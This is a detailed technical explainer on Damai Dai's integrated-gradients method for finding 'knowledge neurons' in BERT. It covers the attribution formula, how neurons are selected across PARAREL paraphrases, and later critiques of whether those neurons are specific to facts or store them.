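# Damai Dai's integrated-gradients method for finding knowledge neurons

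## Background: how a model fills in a fact, and what integrated gradients measures

The knowledge-neuron method finds the few units, called neurons, inside a language model that matter most when the model completes a statement of fact. Damai Dai and five co-authors at Peking University and Microsoft Research released it in April 2021 and published the final version as *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022). They studied BERT, a language model from Google, to learn which of its neurons make it complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin".

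The method combines a guess about where in the network to look for facts with integrated gradients, a technique for dividing the credit for an output among the things that produced it. Both had been published by 2021.

### Filling in the blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained BERT to predict the originals. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every selected token because the marker never appears when people later adapt the model to other tasks. Unlike models that predict the next word, BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank, so the blank can be anywhere in the sentence.

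At the blank, BERT-base (the smaller of the two original BERT models) produces a vector of 768 numbers. An output layer converts this vector into a probability for each of the 30,000 word pieces in the model's vocabulary. The knowledge-neuron method tries to trace the causes of the probability assigned to "Dublin".

In this literature, a relational fact is a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A prompt is a sentence that expresses the fact with the tail entity left blank. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built a test called LAMA from such prompts. They count a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing entity. This definition depends only on the model's output, so it makes facts easy to count but leaves open how the model arrives at the answer. LAMA requires the answer to be a single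 token, a restriction that Dai and colleagues kept and list as a limitation of their work.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand, and they acknowledge that some other wordings would have done better and some worse. This is a bigger problem for studying a model's internals than for a benchmark, because a neuron that matters in "The capital of Ireland is ___" might respond to the fact or to sentences of the form "The X of Y is". The obvious way to tell which is to compare several wordings.

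The wordings come from PARAREL, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They started from the LAMA templates and added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection. They then searched Wikipedia for more phrasings and wrote some themselves, and two more experts reviewed the result. PARAREL has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.63. Graduate students who were shown a sample of template pairs agreed that they were paraphrases in 95.5% of cases.

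Dai and colleagues kept 34 of the relations, which gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, about nine per fact. They report an average of 8.63 templates per relation, the same figure that Elazar and colleagues give for all 38 relations.

PARAREL was built to test whether models answer consistently across paraphrases, and BERT-base did rather badly. It gave the same answer to two paraphrases only 58.5% of the time, even though Elazar and colleagues let it choose only among the possible answers for the relation. It got 45.8% of facts right with the original LAMA template and 27.0% right with every template. So the prompts for one fact will often mix wordings that lead BERT to the right answer with wordings that don't. A method that looks for neurons common to many paraphrases is looking for a stable set of neurons even though BERT's answers often change with the wording, and it seems fair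 to keep this in mind when judging how many neurons the paraphrases share.

### Feed-forward neurons as a memory

BERT-base is a stack of 12 Transformer layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each position separately. With the constant bias terms left out, the FFN computes

$$\text{FFN}(H) = \text{gelu}(H W_1)\, W_2$$

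Here $H$ is the hidden state, the 768 numbers that represent a position at that point in the stack. The matrix $W_1$ expands them to 3,072 numbers. The gelu function then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and $W_2$ reduces the result to 768 numbers. A neuron here is one of the 3,072 units in the middle, and its activation is a single number. The model has twelve layers, so there are 36,864 candidate knowledge neurons at the masked position.

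It helps to write the same formula as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} \text{gelu}(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_1$, and $v_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_2$. Neuron $i$ compares the hidden state with $k_i$ and adds more of $v_i$ to the output when the match is closer. This is a lot like a lookup table with soft matching, in which the $k_i$ are the keys and the $v_i$ are the values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that the inventors of the Transformer pointed out this resemblance in 2017.

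Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys and values contain in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 10 keys from each layer, and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students searched these texts for patterns and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they related more to meaning. For example, one key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

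For the values, Geva and colleagues passed each $v_i$ through the model's output layer, as if it were a finished hidden state, and took the word that scored highest. They checked whether this word matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 upwards the match rate rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In one of their examples, a neuron's key matches phrases about a period of time that end in "a", and the top-scoring word for its value is "while".

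This suggests the hypothesis that led Dai and colleagues to knowledge neurons. If one neuron can detect a time phrase and push the model towards "while", perhaps another detects a question about Ireland's capital and pushes it towards "Dublin".

The evidence for that step was limited. Geva and colleagues studied a model that predicts the next word, which BERT does not do, and the patterns they found were phrases and topics, not facts about particular entities. The 3.5% agreement rate is far above chance but leaves most values unexplained. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differs from that of every individual neuron in it. This suggests that predictions usually come from many neurons added together, which makes it harder to attribute a fact to a handful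 of them. Recent work still uses the key-value reading, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it only as "one interpretation" of the layer. Researchers separately dispute whether the neurons that Dai's method finds store facts.

### Integrated gradients

If the hypothesis is right, some of the 36,864 neurons matter much more than others for "Dublin". The way to find them with the least computation would be to take the gradient, which measures how much the probability of "Dublin" changes when each activation changes slightly. But a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the activation's current value, and the probability may barely change there.

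*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then saturates, staying at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that relies on the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

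Language models saturate in the same way. The gradient of a word's probability $p$ with respect to that word's raw score in the output layer is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The neurons responsible for the facts a model predicts most confidently could therefore look almost irrelevant.

Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients over a whole path. The path begins at a starting value $x'$ (Sundararajan and colleagues call it the baseline), which should represent the absence of any signal, and runs in a straight line to the actual value $x$. For a function $F$ with several inputs, the score of input $i$ is

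$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a starting value of 0, the path is $x = 2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance travelled, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral.

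They defend the method with axioms, since they could find no experiment that told a bad attribution method apart from an oddly behaved model. Dai and colleagues cite two of these axioms as their grounds for building on it:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the starting value differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this, as the saturated function shows.
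- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, their scores must be the same, however differently the networks are built inside. Some rival methods pass the first test by taking one large step in place of a gradient, and then fail this one.

The second axiom guarantees less when integrated gradients is applied to hidden activations instead of the input, because it then covers only the part of the network above those activations. Two models can give the same output for every sentence and still have entirely different hidden neurons, in which case their neuron scores will also differ.

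Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. Each score is therefore in the same units as the output. If the probability of "Dublin" rises from 0.05 to 0.85 along the path, the scores add up to 0.80, and a neuron with a score of 0.08 accounts for a tenth of the rise. The total covers all the values that change together along the path, and values that stay fixed score zero.

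Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs starting at 0 and ending at 1 and 3, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all of the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input throughout, even though setting $x_2$ back to 0 would also reduce the output to 0. An older method from economics, which averages over the different orders in which the inputs could switch on, gives each input ½, and they concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". So a low score for a neuron doesn't prove that the model could do without it.

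The axioms single out integrated gradients less than the 2017 paper claimed. It stated that methods which add up gradients along a path are the only ones that satisfy a certain set of axioms, and borrowed the proof from the economics of cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the borrowed proof assumes functions that never decrease, as costs never fall when demand grows. Neural networks don't always meet this condition, and the claim as stated is false. They repaired it by adding another axiom. Several similar proofs have followed, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The axioms are good reasons to prefer integrated gradients to a raw gradient, but they don't make it the only correct measure of importance.

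The starting value is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for pictures and all-zero word vectors for text. A known drawback of the black image is that a pixel that is already black doesn't change along the path, so it scores zero even when it is part of the pictured object, such as a blackbird. For a feed-forward neuron, zero is easier to justify, because a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the layer's output.

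### From inputs to internal parts

Integrated gradients originally scored inputs, such as pixels and words. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units by measuring how much of the input's credit flows through each one. They also showed that the size of an activation is a poor guide to importance, because a strongly active unit may be lowering the output. In an image classifier, they switched off units one at a time and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. This drop had a correlation of 0.79 with their measure, 0.07 with raw activation and 0.92 with gradient times activation, though they warn that switching off single units artificially favours gradient times activation.

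The more direct predecessor is *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020). Three of its four authors, Yaru Hao, Li Dong and Furu Wei, also worked on the knowledge-neuron paper. Hao and colleagues scored the attention weights inside BERT, the numbers that control how much each token draws on each other token. They treated the weights themselves as the input, raised them from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, and added up the gradients of the model's output across those steps.

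Large attention weights often mattered little. In one example, the marker that separates two sentences received a lot of attention but almost no credit. To test the scores, Hao and colleagues removed attention heads, the 12 parallel units that make up each attention block. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer sharply reduced accuracy, while keeping only those two preserved most of it. Ranking heads by their average attention weight was much less effective at separating important heads from unimportant ones. Dai's method applies the same procedure to the feed-forward network, using neuron activations in place of attention weights.

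## Scoring neurons and keeping those shared across paraphrases

The method first scores every neuron for each prompt, then compares the high scorers across all the prompts that express the same fact.

### The formula

For a prompt $x$, Dai and colleagues write $P_x(\hat{w}_i^{(l)})$ for the probability that BERT gives the correct answer when they fix neuron $i$ of layer $l$ at the value $\hat{w}_i^{(l)}$. The neuron's attribution score is

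$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients with a starting value of zero. The term $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the neuron's activation at the masked position when BERT reads the prompt normally, and the derivative is the rate at which the probability of "Dublin" changes as $\alpha$ scales the activation from zero to that value.

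Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over $m = 20$ steps:

$$\frac{\overline{w}_i^{(l)}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\big(\tfrac{k}{m} \overline{w}_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}$$

The first gradient comes from one-twentieth of the normal activation and the last from the full activation.

As written, the formula moves one neuron and leaves the rest of the network to respond. In that case the integral has a simple answer. By the chain rule, the derivative of $P_x(\alpha \overline{w}_i^{(l)})$ with respect to $\alpha$ is the gradient times $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$, which is exactly the quantity under the integral once the factor in front moves inside. So

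$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} P_x(\alpha \overline{w}_i^{(l)})\, d\alpha = P_x(\overline{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$$

A neuron's score is the drop in the probability of "Dublin" when that neuron is set to zero. This is easy to interpret, but it makes the integral unnecessary. One could run BERT once normally and once for each neuron with only that neuron set to zero, then subtract each resulting probability from the normal one. That takes 36,865 runs per prompt and gives exact scores, whereas the 20-step sum takes 737,280 gradient computations and gives approximate ones.

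### One neuron at a time, or a whole layer

The reported running time suggests that Dai and colleagues did not move neurons one at a time. They report that finding the neurons for a fact with 9 prompts takes 13.3 seconds on average on Nvidia V100 chips. Moving neurons one at a time would take 9 × 36,864 × 20 passes through the model, or about 6.6 million. Finishing in 13.3 seconds would require about 500,000 passes a second, which is several times more arithmetic than a V100 can do at peak speed.

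The alternative is to scale all 3,072 neurons in a layer together. One backward pass then gives the gradient for every neuron in the layer, which reduces the total to 9 × 12 × 20 = 2,160 passes. That is about 160 passes a second, a normal speed for BERT-base.

The runtime of a separate replication library, *knowledge-neurons*, provides a second check. According to its documentation, processing all of PARAREL, including the suppression and amplification tests, takes "a day or so" on a good GPU. Getting through roughly 250,000 prompts in that time requires about 700 passes a second if whole layers are scaled at once, which is feasible in the library's batches of 20, but about 2 million a second if neurons are scaled one at a time.

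So the code that Dai, Dong and colleagues released, also under the name *knowledge-neurons*, almost certainly scales the layer. The formula for this joint path looks nearly the same, except that $\alpha$ now multiplies the vector $\overline{\mathbf{w}}^{(l)}$ of all the layer's activations:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{joint}}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \overline{\mathbf{w}}^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

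By completeness, the scores in a layer now add up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero at the masked position. Each neuron's score is a share of that total and may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

A toy model with two neurons shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is $P = \text{sigmoid}(2a + 2b - 1)$, where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and both activations, $a$ and $b$, are 1. Then $P$ is 0.953, and it falls to 0.731 if one activation is set to zero and to 0.269 if both are.

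| Score | Each neuron | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.090 | 0.181 |
| One-neuron path | 0.222 | 0.443 |
| Joint path | 0.342 | 0.684 |

The one-neuron path gives the true effect of removing one neuron (0.953 − 0.731), and the joint path divides the true effect of removing both (0.953 − 0.269). The joint score is higher because either neuron can largely make up for the loss of the other. Gradient times activation is too low on either count, since the sigmoid has already flattened out at 0.953. (These are exact integrals. Twenty steps give 0.214 for the one-neuron path, about 3% too low.)

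The joint score can also be lower than the one-neuron score. If the constant is −5 instead of −1, the probability of the answer is only 0.269, and both paths end before the steepest part of the sigmoid. The one-neuron path again gives 0.222, but the joint path gives 0.131. BERT gets many PARAREL prompts wrong, so this case is probably common in practice.

Comparing scores across layers is also a problem. The method ranks scores from all 12 layers together, even though each layer has its own path and its own total, and nothing makes the 12 totals add up to the model's whole output.

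### Moving the activation or moving the input

Conductance, an earlier measure for hidden units by Dhamdhere and colleagues, uses a different path. It moves the model's input, such as the word vectors, from a blank starting value to the real sentence, and the network determines how the hidden activations change along the way. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a neuron's total conductance equals integrated gradients on the hidden units along the path that the moving input produces. That path can bend, and a neuron's activation can rise above its final value before coming back down.

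Dai's method keeps the prompt fixed and runs the layers below the chosen one normally. It changes only the chosen layer's activations at the mask, scaling them linearly from zero to their original values. The score therefore measures what a neuron adds once BERT has processed the prompt, whereas conductance measures how much of the words' effect passes through the neuron.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a model. They describe the activation version as ordinary integrated gradients "pretending that y is an input variable", where y is the internal unit. They trace it to 2025 work on circuits by Marks and colleagues, although their formula for a zero starting value has the same form as Dai's from 2021. They also warn that methods of this kind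 need not satisfy the original axioms. This problem seems limited for the joint path, because completeness still holds within each layer.

### What the 20 steps add

If the output changes linearly with a neuron's activation, the gradient is constant along the path that varies only that neuron, so one gradient gives the same score as 20. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested how common this is. For most models, they used 1,000 factual prompts and 100 random neurons per prompt. They shifted each activation up and down by up to 2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They called a neuron linear if the absolute correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95.

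By this standard, 92% of neurons were linear in BERT-base, 97% in Llama2-7B and only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier report by the same researchers, used a stricter cut-off of 0.99 and still found that 89% were linear in BERT-base.

The 20 steps may still be useful. Most random neurons have very little influence on any one answer, and a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, which is roughly how Zhao and colleagues explain their result. Dai's method is meant to find the neurons with the largest effects, where curvature is most likely to matter. The activations of those neurons may also cover a larger range. The average activation in BERT-base is −0.04, but the highest activation averages 4.83 across prompts, so the path to zero for the most active neurons is much longer than a shift of 2.

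The steps are easier to justify for the joint path. When Zhao and colleagues shifted many neurons at once, their straight-line predictions became less accurate as the group grew. The correlation with the actual change stayed at 0.7 or above with 4,096 neurons. But their shifts were at most 0.5, while Dai's joint path takes 3,072 neurons to zero. In the toy model, the single gradient is too low by a factor of 2.5 for the one-neuron path and 3.8 for the joint path.

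Zhao and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with the slopes they had measured and found correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 in two BERT models. These correlations are of limited use for judging the method's accuracy, because integrated gradients multiplies the slope by the activation. A neuron with a steep slope and an activation near zero therefore gets a low score, which is correct if the goal is to measure what the neuron is contributing now. The integration steps also take time, so on Llama2-7B the method took 19.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 seconds for a plain gradient.

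Nobody seems to have reported how much Dai's final list of neurons would change with one step instead of 20. That comparison would be a more direct test of whether the extra steps matter than correlations over random neurons.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues expect some of the high scorers on any one prompt to carry "syntactic or lexical information", and they use the paraphrases to remove them. The selection has four steps:

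1. Collect several varied prompts for the same fact.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above a threshold, set as a fraction of the highest score on that prompt. This is the coarse set.
4. Keep the neurons that are in the coarse sets of more than a chosen share of the prompts. This is refining, and the survivors are the knowledge neurons.

An invented example uses nine paraphrased prompts about Ireland's capital. On the first prompt, the highest score is 0.10, so with a fraction of 0.2 every neuron scoring above 0.02 enters the coarse set. Across all nine prompts, neuron A passes eight times, neuron B six times and neuron C three times. Neuron C passes only in prompts that begin "The capital of", and any plausible rule would exclude it, as it should. Neuron B passes in 67% of the prompts, so with no change to BERT it counts as a knowledge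 neuron under a 50% rule but not under a 70% rule.

The difference between the two rules depends on the number of paraphrases. Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates. With exactly four, a neuron needs three passes under either rule. With 20, it needs 11 under one rule and 15 under the other.

Because the threshold in step 3 is relative, every prompt counts equally. If BERT gives "Dublin" almost no chance on some wording, the highest score there might be 0.001, and a neuron with a score of 0.0003 still enters the coarse set. None of the four steps checks whether BERT answers the prompt correctly. A positive threshold also removes every neuron that lowers the answer's probability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, increasing a neuron's activation lowered that probability about as often as it raised it, so the coarse sets probably leave out many neurons that affect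 the answer.

The settings changed between the two versions of the paper. In 2021, Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 of the highest score and a 50% sharing rule on a random sample of 50 facts per relation, and found an average of 5.99 neurons per fact. In 2022, they lowered the threshold to 0.2, which enlarges the coarse sets, and raised the sharing rule to 70%, which shrinks the final set. They then adjusted the sharing rule until the average number of neurons was between 2 and 5. The final average was 4.13.

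The small number of neurons is therefore a result of the procedure. The average of 4.13 is not evidence that BERT keeps a fact in about four neurons, because the adjustment would have produced an average between 2 and 5 in any case. The 2021 figure is less circular because the thresholds were fixed, but other thresholds would have given a different figure. Zhao and colleagues also found no natural cut-off. When they ranked all neurons by the size of their effect and added up the effects, the total kept rising until they had included every neuron.

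Refining also leaves a lot unfiltered, because paraphrases vary the wording but keep the head entity, the relation and the answer the same. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context would remain, and so would one that responds to any question about a city. Neuron 1,122 in layer 10, from the 2021 examples, seems to be such a neuron, since it is listed both for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. The obvious remedy, which is on the replication library's to-do list, is to add prompts that express a different fact in the same words and discard the neurons that also score highly on those.

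### Do paraphrases share neurons?

Refining assumes that the neurons responsible for a fact score highly however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on 27,610 PARAREL facts, using GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They found the neurons for each paraphrase separately, with Dai's method and two others based on integrated gradients. For each fact they computed a consistency score, the number of neurons that appear for at least two paraphrases divided by the number that appear for any. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1.

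For example, the wordings "has the position of" and "holds the position of" produce much the same neurons for the fact that Suleiman I was a shah, but different neurons for the fact that the politician Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor.

With Dai's method, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2-7B and 84% in LLaMA3-8B. The other two methods gave similar figures. The shares depend on the cut-off. When Chen and colleagues let an algorithm choose it, the GPT-2 figure rose to 59%. Even the consistent facts averaged a score of only about 0.2 in GPT-2.

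This is weaker evidence against refining than it seems. Suppose five neurons score highly on all nine paraphrases of a fact, and each paraphrase adds ten false positives of its own. The consistency score is 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.05, so the fact counts as inconsistent. But refining would discard the 90 false positives and keep the five shared neurons, as intended.

Chen and colleagues' erasure test is harder to explain away. They set to zero the feed-forward weights corresponding to the neurons found for one wording, then measured how often the model failed on that wording and on the others.

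| Model | Inconsistent facts: same wording fails | Inconsistent facts: other wordings fail | Consistent facts: other wordings fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 9% | 47% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 36% | 11% | 34% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 34% | 4% | 30% |

If five shared neurons carried an inconsistent fact, erasing them should also have damaged the other wordings, but it mostly didn't. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together worked better, with a 60% failure rate on other wordings in GPT-2. However, it also tripled GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for these facts are associated with the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization.

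They did not test BERT, and their prompts don't suit their models perfectly. GPT-2 and the LLaMA models predict the next word, so the blank should be at the end of the sentence. Several of the example prompts put it in the middle, as in "Joe Torre plays in [MASK] position." The replication library's documentation says that PARAREL "isn't applicable" to GPT-like models for this reason. Such prompts may cause some of the inconsistency, but they seem unlikely to account for 84% of facts in LLaMA3-8B.

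Whether BERT has as many inconsistent facts is unknown, and the average number of knowledge neurons isn't enough to tell. If the coarse sets for a group of facts barely overlapped, the 2022 procedure would lower the sharing threshold until enough neurons remained. The average can also include both facts with ten shared neurons and facts with none. It would be much more informative to report how many neurons pass the threshold for each fact before any adjustment.

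## Whether the neurons found this way hold the fact

The name "knowledge neuron" runs together three claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot in strength:

- Influence: changing the neuron's activation changes the probability of the answer.
- Specificity: the neuron matters for this fact and for little else.
- Storage: the link between Ireland and Dublin is in the neuron's own weights, so the neuron supplies the answer and doesn't just pass on something that another part of the model worked out.

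A neuron can influence BERT's answer without being specific to the fact or storing it. For example, a neuron that makes BERT more likely to predict city names in general influences the answer "Dublin" without being specific to it. Even a neuron that matters only for Ireland's capital might not store it, because an attention head could have retrieved "Dublin" in an earlier layer and the neuron might only strengthen it.

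### Influence

Dai and colleagues tested whether a fact's knowledge neurons influence the model's answer by setting their activations to zero (suppression) or doubling them (amplification). In the 2022 version, suppression lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and amplification raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. In the 2021 version, when they kept about six neurons per fact instead of four, suppression lowered the probability by 37.03% and amplification raised it by 46.42%.

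The 2022 version adds a comparison method, activation ranking, which selects neurons the same way but scores each one by its raw activation. Suppressing the neurons it picked lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.47%, and amplifying them also lowered it, by 1.27%. So a few of the 36,864 neurons do affect the answer's probability, but selecting the most active ones doesn't find them.

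The suppression result is less surprising than it seems, because the attribution score already estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Suppressing high-scoring neurons should therefore lower the probability of the correct answer. Dai and colleagues collected new sentences for measuring activations because they thought it unfair to reuse the prompts they had used to find the neurons, but they don't describe doing the same for the suppression test.

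Amplification is a slightly more independent test, because it takes each neuron beyond the range that the score covers. But if knowledge neurons have the nearly linear effects that Zhao and colleagues found for most BERT-base neurons, doubling an activation adds about as much as zeroing it removes, so the two averages of 31% and 29% are roughly as expected. Readers who discussed the 2021 version online soon after its release made the related point that any neuron with a large gradient on a prompt would behave this way, whatever its function.

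The same readers doubted that the attribution method mattered much. Integrated gradients might be just a noisy way to find the neurons whose removal does the most damage, and one could search for those directly. The comparison with activation ranking only partly addresses this objection. It shows that the choice of score matters, but raw activation is a weak baseline, since Dhamdhere and colleagues had already found that it barely correlates with the effect of switching a unit off. The 2022 version doesn't compare integrated gradients with direct removal. A direct search would take about 330,000 runs of BERT for a fact with nine prompts, which is slow but practical for a sample of facts.

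Another early objection was that suppressing the neurons leaves most of the answer's probability intact, 63% of it in 2021 and 71% in 2022. BERT evidently has other ways of reaching the answer. A defender replied that finding the neurons behind about 40% of the probability would still be progress. That seems fair, but the percentages don't measure how much of a fact the neurons hold, because other neurons may partly compensate for the suppressed ones. An average relative change also doesn't show how often BERT's first choice changed, and Petroni and colleagues use the first choice to judge whether a model knows a fact.

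### Specificity

In 2021, Dai and colleagues tested whether one fact's neurons were specific to it by suppressing them and measuring the effect on an unrelated fact. The probability of the unrelated answer fell by 0.39% on average. When they amplified the neurons instead, it fell by 0.15%. They described this as almost no effect.

One critic thought 0.39% was rather large for six neurons, which are only 0.016% of the total. If every set of six did the same damage and the damage compounded, removing a tenth of all neurons would cut the probability of correct answers about elevenfold. The critic expected a much smaller drop, because BERT is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of units. On this view, knowledge neurons matter more than ordinary neurons even for unrelated facts. The comparison is loose, because BERT's dropout acts on the output of each feed-forward layer and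 not on the neurons inside it. Suppressing six random neurons would have settled the question, but the 2022 version dropped the unrelated-facts test.

In its place, the 2022 version reports how many neurons different facts share. Two facts with the same relation have 1.23 knowledge neurons in common on average, and two facts with different relations have 0.09. The average fact has 4.13 knowledge neurons, so two facts with the same relation, such as two countries' capitals, share about 30% of theirs. An overlap of 0.09 is small, but it is roughly 200 times the overlap between random sets of that size.

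These numbers are better evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation than that they are specific to a fact. A harder test would be to suppress the neurons for Ireland's capital and then ask BERT for the capital of France. If the probability of "Paris" fell nearly as much as that of "Dublin", the neurons would be tied to capitals in general.

The activation test has a similar weakness. Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect sentences that contain both entities of a fact, and masked the tail entity. They also collected sentences that contain only the head entity, and masked a random word. In the 2022 version, knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences with both entities and 0.019 on those with only the head entity. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to wordings outside PARAREL, and that the head entity alone isn't enough to activate them. But the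 masked word in the first kind of sentence is always the answer, such as a city, while in the second it can be any word. A neuron that responds whenever the masked word should be a city would produce much the same gap.

The 2021 version also ranks the sentences that contain both entities by how strongly they activate the neurons. For Azerbaijan and Baku, the neurons were most active on "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" (9.40) and least active on a sentence about sunrise in Baku (0.54), so they respond to the relation as well as to the two names. But an early critic pointed out that this is unsurprising, because the neurons were selected on prompts that combine the country, the city and the word "capital".

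A more serious challenge is that the same search finds neurons for things that aren't facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues ran it on English grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, such as "Carl cures ___ horses". They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into 1,000 sentences and searched for shared neurons, using the thresholds from Dai and colleagues (2022).

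One neuron, in the eleventh of BERT's twelve layers, turned up for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Another, in the tenth layer, turned up for every pair with "these" or "those". Neither turned up for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words that were not used in the search, including "both" and "several", and more likely to predict most singular ones.

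Facts and grammar also look alike on the other measures. Niu and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in the topmost layers. To get two to five neurons, they had to set the sharing threshold between 62% and 78% of prompts for the grammatical tests they list, and between 52% and 81% for the factual relations. Finding a small set of neurons near the top of the network, shared by many prompts, therefore does not show that the method has found a fact.

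They also report how many neurons pass a fixed 70% rule before any adjustment. Across the PARAREL relations in their comparison, the average per fact ranges from 0.2 to 10.5 neurons, a difference that the 2022 average of 4.13 does not show. An average of 0.2 means that at least four in five facts have no knowledge neurons until the search relaxes its rule.

In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers like BERT-base, the high-scoring neurons seem even less specific. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied integrated gradients to the neurons of the last layer and took the 20 top scorers for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers were as varied as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold.

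On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had identified from ordinary text, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Some of the 27 are active on most words, while others push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Balogh calls them routing neurons, theorizing that they regulate how the layer adjusts a prediction rather than hold its subject matter. Balogh acknowledges that the comparison with chance exaggerates the effect, because integrated gradients selects influential neurons and these influence nearly everything.

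Balogh doesn't describe refining across paraphrases, but that would probably not have removed neurons that score highly on almost every prompt. Such neurons still can't make up much of Dai's final sets in BERT, because the overlap between facts with different relations is only 0.09. Either BERT has fewer of them or they fall below the threshold.

### Storage

Editing is the most direct test of storage that Dai and colleagues tried. If a neuron's value vector holds the answer, changing that vector should change the model's answer. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of the fact's knowledge neurons and added the new answer's word vector.

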